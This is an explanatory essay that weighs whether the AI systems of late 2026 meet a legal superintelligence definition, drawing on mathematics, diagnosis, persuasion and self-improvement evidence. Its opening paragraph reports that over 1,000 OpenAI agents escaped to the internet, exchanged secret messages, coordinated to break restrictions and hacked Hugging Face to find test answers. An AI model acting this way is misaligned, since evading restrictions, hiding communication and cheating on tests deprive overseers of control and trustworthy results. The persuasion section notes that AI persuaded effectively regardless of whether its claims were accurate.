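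The sponsors' main argument is about control. In the announcement, Sanders notes that the leaders of the major AI companies admit they do not fully understand the technology, and Casar complains that it is "less regulated than the average food truck". They cite an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Axios reports that the agents also hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers to a test. The sponsors also quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuse all three of doing nothing meaningful to back them up.

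These are reasons to regulate systems that escape control, which a system can do without matching people across a broad range of tasks. The July agents broke out because they were good at hacking and working together. The incident therefore supports the second part of the definition, and the rules on dangerous abilities, more strongly than the comparison with human performance.

The most serious objection to that comparison is that a developer could not tell in advance whether a system was legal. The study by Aguilera Briones concerns AGI, but its main finding applies here too, because the summary gives no tests, no rule for combining scores and no pass mark. This would matter less in a rule that only triggered an inspection. Aguilera Briones notes that false alarms are tolerable in a definition meant to prompt early protective action, but not in one meant to settle whether a system has reached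 the threshold. The Ban Act needs its definition for both purposes. It is supposed to stop dangerous projects early, but a mistaken verdict could send someone to prison or subject a company to what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Whether products already on sale would be illegal also depends on the details missing from the summary.

The proposed agency could fill some of the gaps. It would have a board of expert advisers and would write the rules for reviewing models, so it could publish tests and a pass mark before anyone faced prosecution. It would then write the standard, certify who had met it and revise it when necessary, and Aguilera Briones would want someone outside the agency to be able to check those powers. Developers would also need to know which version of the tests applied, because the pass mark could change during the months it takes to train a large model.

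## Whether the AI systems of 2026 meet the definition

Nobody has tested an AI system on a full list of human-relevant tasks, so any judgment about the systems of late 2026 has to combine evidence from separate studies. The strongest evidence of superhuman performance comes from mathematics, medical diagnosis and persuasion. Studies in these three fields compared AI systems with very different human competitors and used different rules.

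### The Riemann hypothesis

The 1859 Riemann hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Under the hypothesis, all the important zeros lie on a single line. For a long time, mathematicians knew only that each of these zeros was less than 1/2 away from the line. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, AI had reduced this limit to 3/8 before the full proof appeared on 20 November 2026.

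Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's Claude models. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Volunteers also confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, not a similar but easier statement.

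The comparison here is with every mathematician who worked on the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, using whatever tools they had. That is close to the group benchmark, and the work took well under a year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's timeline of the main advances, which starts with a result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends 41 days later.

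But Claude had Alpöge's help. He writes that he had the two of them combining two quite different ideas and guided them to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis when asked to, although it found a new result along the way. Alpöge's guidance may explain the later success, or the later model may have been better. Alpöge and Claude together outperformed the whole field, but nobody knows how far Claude would have got without him.

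Other proofs needed less expert help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts the number of significant results at 706. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes how a self-described "math noob" spent a month of free time getting AI to prove a conjecture that the mathematician John Conway posed 50 years earlier. These cases are better evidence of what the machines can do by themselves, but weaker evidence that they outperform the whole field, because far fewer people had tried to solve most of these problems.

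One person, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may also have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician published Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft on the day Alpöge released his proof, and readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. If Masullo can repair it, Claude's lead over the best individual on this problem will look more like a matter of speed.

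How well Claude did also depends on whether the task was to prove the theorem or to help mathematicians understand why it is true. Claude fully succeeded at the first, but most of the work on the second remains. Torres notes that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost three years to read at two minutes a page for eight hours a day. Aaronson expects extracting the main ideas to take years.

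### Diagnosis from published cases

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, uses language models to simulate a panel of clinical experts. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary.

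In a simulation, Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General physicians got 22 per cent right without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and web searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

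These are large leads, but the physicians were generalists. As 박 points out, specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle such difficult cases. The study therefore shows that the system outperforms a typical general physician, which is a much lower standard than outperforming the best doctor for each case.

The study could not have shown that the system outperforms doctors as a group. The researchers marked each answer against a known diagnosis, so doctors had already solved every case, perhaps with more time and more tests than the simulation allowed. In that sense the medical profession scores 100 per cent, and no machine could score higher. To find out whether a machine can outperform the profession, researchers would need cases that nobody has solved and a way to confirm the answers later, such as a new genetic test.

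Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should provide better evidence.

### Persuasion by text

The human rivals in the persuasion experiments were chosen more carefully. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, usually lasting about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a non-political chat.

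| Persuaders | Number of people | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models, in the first two studies | – | 13.9 |

The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The most persuasive of them won £1,000. For the second study, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They scored slightly higher with this coaching, but the difference was not statistically significant.

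On this task, the AI had a higher estimated effect than any of the 275 individuals in the first two studies. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that groups they didn't test, such as salespeople, negotiators and politicians, might do better.

Whether the AI was *much* better is less clear. The AI Futures Project's rule requires a lead of twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If the average canvasser stands in for the median professional, that gap is 9.9 − 6.9 = 3.0 points, so the AI would need a lead of 6.0. Its lead of 4.0 falls short. (This is only a rough calculation, because the canvassers took part in a separate study.)

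The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited another version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead disappeared, and that version did as well as the coached debaters, to within about 1.7 points. In Bostrom's terms, the advantage seems to come from speed rather than quality. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were true.

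The advantage is still real for a campaign that can use the AI at full speed, but the contest would be a draw under a definition that gives both sides the same typing speed. Nobody tested a team of people either. Five or six debaters typing at once could write as many words per reply as the AI, though they would still be much slower and might contradict each other.

In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a different subject, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The AI's effect on political attitudes lasted longer, but after five to ten months it had shrunk to 1.9 points, only 1.5 points more than the human persuaders' effect.

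### The gaps in the profile

These results cover only a small part of what people do. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Physical work is a clear gap, because a language model cannot lift a patient or fry an egg without a robot, and none of the results above involved one. Genewein and colleagues leave predictions about robotics out of their report.

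The effect of a low score in physical work depends on how much weight that work gets. Suppose an AI had the same 47-point lead in all cognitive work that MAI-DxO had on the hard cases, but scored 0 in physical work, where the best people score 90. Its average would be higher than theirs only if physical work carried less than about a third of the weight (47/137). The assumed lead is generous to the AI, because its lead over the best specialists would presumably be smaller than its lead over generalists.

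Current systems also have gaps in cognitive work. Mowshowitz describes a Claude model that put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". Its forecast did not account for the possibility that someone might be asking because the proof already existed, which many people would have suspected. Superforecasters were also too pessimistic. Williams reports that they gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Their question was somewhat broader, but their forecast was still much better than the model's.

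In the persuasion experiments, some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Participants could barely tell the difference, so a model could be the best persuader in the study even if it was among the least accurate.

The best evidence about work that lasts longer than a conversation comes from programming. Genewein and colleagues mention the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which is extraordinarily fast by human standards. But the old program already specifies what the new one has to do, so engineers can check one against the other. A task like planning a wedding has no such reference, and what the couple wants may change during the work.

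Google DeepMind's own engineering suggests that people still matter in more open-ended work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This suggests that the systems could complete only about one change in eight without help. It doesn't show how much of the work people did, because the figure counts a small correction the same as a week of design.

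We know less about how well AI learns on the job. The persuasion study gave its debaters weeks to prepare, hours of practice and then coaching, but it did not follow an AI model as it learned a new role. The diagnosis study measured MAI-DxO's existing abilities. Neither study shows whether a system would meet Nielsen's definition, which depends on how quickly the system can learn.

### AI that helps to build AI

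A system could have all these gaps and still meet the indirect criterion if it could improve itself enough to close them. In late 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'" and described the current stage as AI that improves parts of its successor with increasing autonomy. *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, a Scientific American article that quotes Clark, explained that people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress.

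Evidence from late 2026 seems to conflict. In the October report, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of model capabilities had kept rising steadily, and the company attributed one unusually good model to more computing power and organisational investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes an interview published on 29 November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. By this he meant AI helping to build its successors.

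The third comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) analyses data from OpenAI on how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures the models' prediction errors, so lower is better. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

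The capability index reflects what Google DeepMind's finished models can do. Kavukcuoglu gave a manager's judgement about why those models had improved. The loss figures come from a different company and measure prediction errors, which can fall without an equal gain on tasks that people want done. The loss figures also do not separate AI's contribution from that of more chips, better data or new ideas from human researchers.

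Google DeepMind's two statements could both be true. Suppose each year's progress takes 30 per cent more research than the previous year's, and AI does all the extra work. Capabilities would rise at the same rate as before, but AI would be a major reason for it, because progress would otherwise have slowed. Another possible explanation is that Kavukcuoglu, who was speaking several weeks after the report, had newer results in mind.

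AI could write most of the code without speeding up the research much, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret the results. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes that part instant, the other 60 per cent remains, so the project finishes about 1.7 times as fast. AI would have to do the remaining parts too, or make them unnecessary, to speed up the project much more.

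None of this evidence shows a system improving itself without people. Google DeepMind's staff were closely involved in its code, and Kavukcuoglu's description of AI helping to build its successors doesn't imply that people had stopped contributing. The loss figures don't show how the work at OpenAI was divided. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

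Yudkowsky thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence that faster AI self-improvement may be close. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the result to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is not yet weapons-grade but might become so through the same process.

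The argument is strongest for work that a computer can score, such as reducing pretraining loss. In 2017, the Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in days by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Parts of AI research may therefore improve quickly. The argument is weaker for choosing which questions are worth studying, and weaker still for nursing, where a good result may take months to appear and patients may disagree about what counts as one.

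No one has published a test of what the systems of 2026 could build without human help by a fixed deadline, so we can't say whether they meet the indirect criterion.

### Tools and teams of agents

The diagnosis study shows how much tools can change a comparison even without self-improvement. Textbooks and web searches raised the physicians' score from 22 to 36 per cent. MAI-DxO also had help from the software that organises its simulated panel. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian account of the study, Сизов (2026) says that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that Microsoft's software added more. Combining the software with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results.

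The 83 per cent is a direct achievement of the software and the models if the examiner treats them as one system. If the examiner is judging only GPT-5.5, the relevant score is the one it gets without Microsoft's system.

The same question applies on a larger scale to teams of agents, which are running copies of a model that can use tools and act over many steps. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had to translate known mathematics into Lean and fill in every detail. This was less original than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it was a very large job.

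If "system" means the whole team, the proof is mostly a direct achievement, though the researcher deserves some credit. If it means one agent, the proof shows what many copies can do together, and a single agent might have needed far longer. An examiner who counts the whole team should state how many copies were in it and what they cost.

A clearer case of indirect achievement is an AI that designs something that outperforms anything people had made. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI, and improved the circuits of production chips. Better algorithms and chips can speed up later AI systems, so these inventions are small steps along the self-improvement route. They are still very specialised, and a more efficient chip does not give the model running on it the physical abilities or judgement to look after a patient.

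### Claims and denials of arrival

People who call existing systems "superintelligence" often mean something narrower than outperforming all humans at everything. Microsoft titled its announcement of the diagnosis results *Building Medical Superintelligence*, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called them an important step towards "medical superintelligence". Under a definition limited to one field, AI may be closer to superintelligence in text persuasion than in diagnosis, because the persuasion AI beat the best individuals in its study, not just typical practitioners. The US government uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, regardless of performance.

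Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expect superintelligence within years, according to Scientific American, which defines it as exceeding the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. In 2024, Altman suggested that it could arrive in "a few thousand days". If that means three thousand days, the period ends in late 2032 or early 2033, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

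Yudkowsky, in his uranium comparison, also does not claim that superintelligence has arrived. He is concerned about the indirect version, in which methods that work for mathematics lead to much stronger AI. Williams doubts that the systems themselves are broad enough, since skill at proofs may not carry over to less formal tasks. They could both be right about the systems of 2026, because a system that cannot do a less formal task, such as planning a wedding, might still be good enough at AI research to help build one that can.

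Genewein and colleagues treat even AGI as not yet built, and they require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. Their standard is therefore much higher than Suleyman's.

### Verdicts under four versions

The table applies the definition with physical work included. "Best individual" means the best person at each task.

| Version | Do the systems of late 2026 qualify? | Main reason |
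|---|---|---|
| Direct, best individual | No | They are ahead in some mathematics and text persuasion, but language models cannot do physical work by themselves, and nobody has compared MAI-DxO with the best specialists |
| Direct, large group | No | The Riemann hypothesis is the strongest case, but an expert guided the work, and comparable wins in most other fields are missing |
| Indirect, best individual | Not shown | AI contributes to AI research, but people still steer much of it, and nobody has measured what a system would achieve alone by a deadline |
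| Indirect, large group | Not shown | The same evidence is missing, and the system would have to build something that outperforms whole fields |

If the definition covered only cognitive tasks, the first verdict would be less certain. The remaining evidence against the systems would be their uneven accuracy, the forecasting error and the human help that most of Google DeepMind's code changes needed. This is good evidence that they are not reliably better than the best people at every cognitive task, though newer models may have fixed some of these faults. The second verdict would still be no, because outperforming the best doctor or programmer is much easier than outperforming the whole profession.

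The indirect verdicts could change with little warning. A laboratory might already have a system that could build a broadly superhuman successor within a year, but if people keep taking part in the research, outsiders could not easily tell how much the system needed them. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the system's performance with and without human researchers, given the same amount of time and number of chips.
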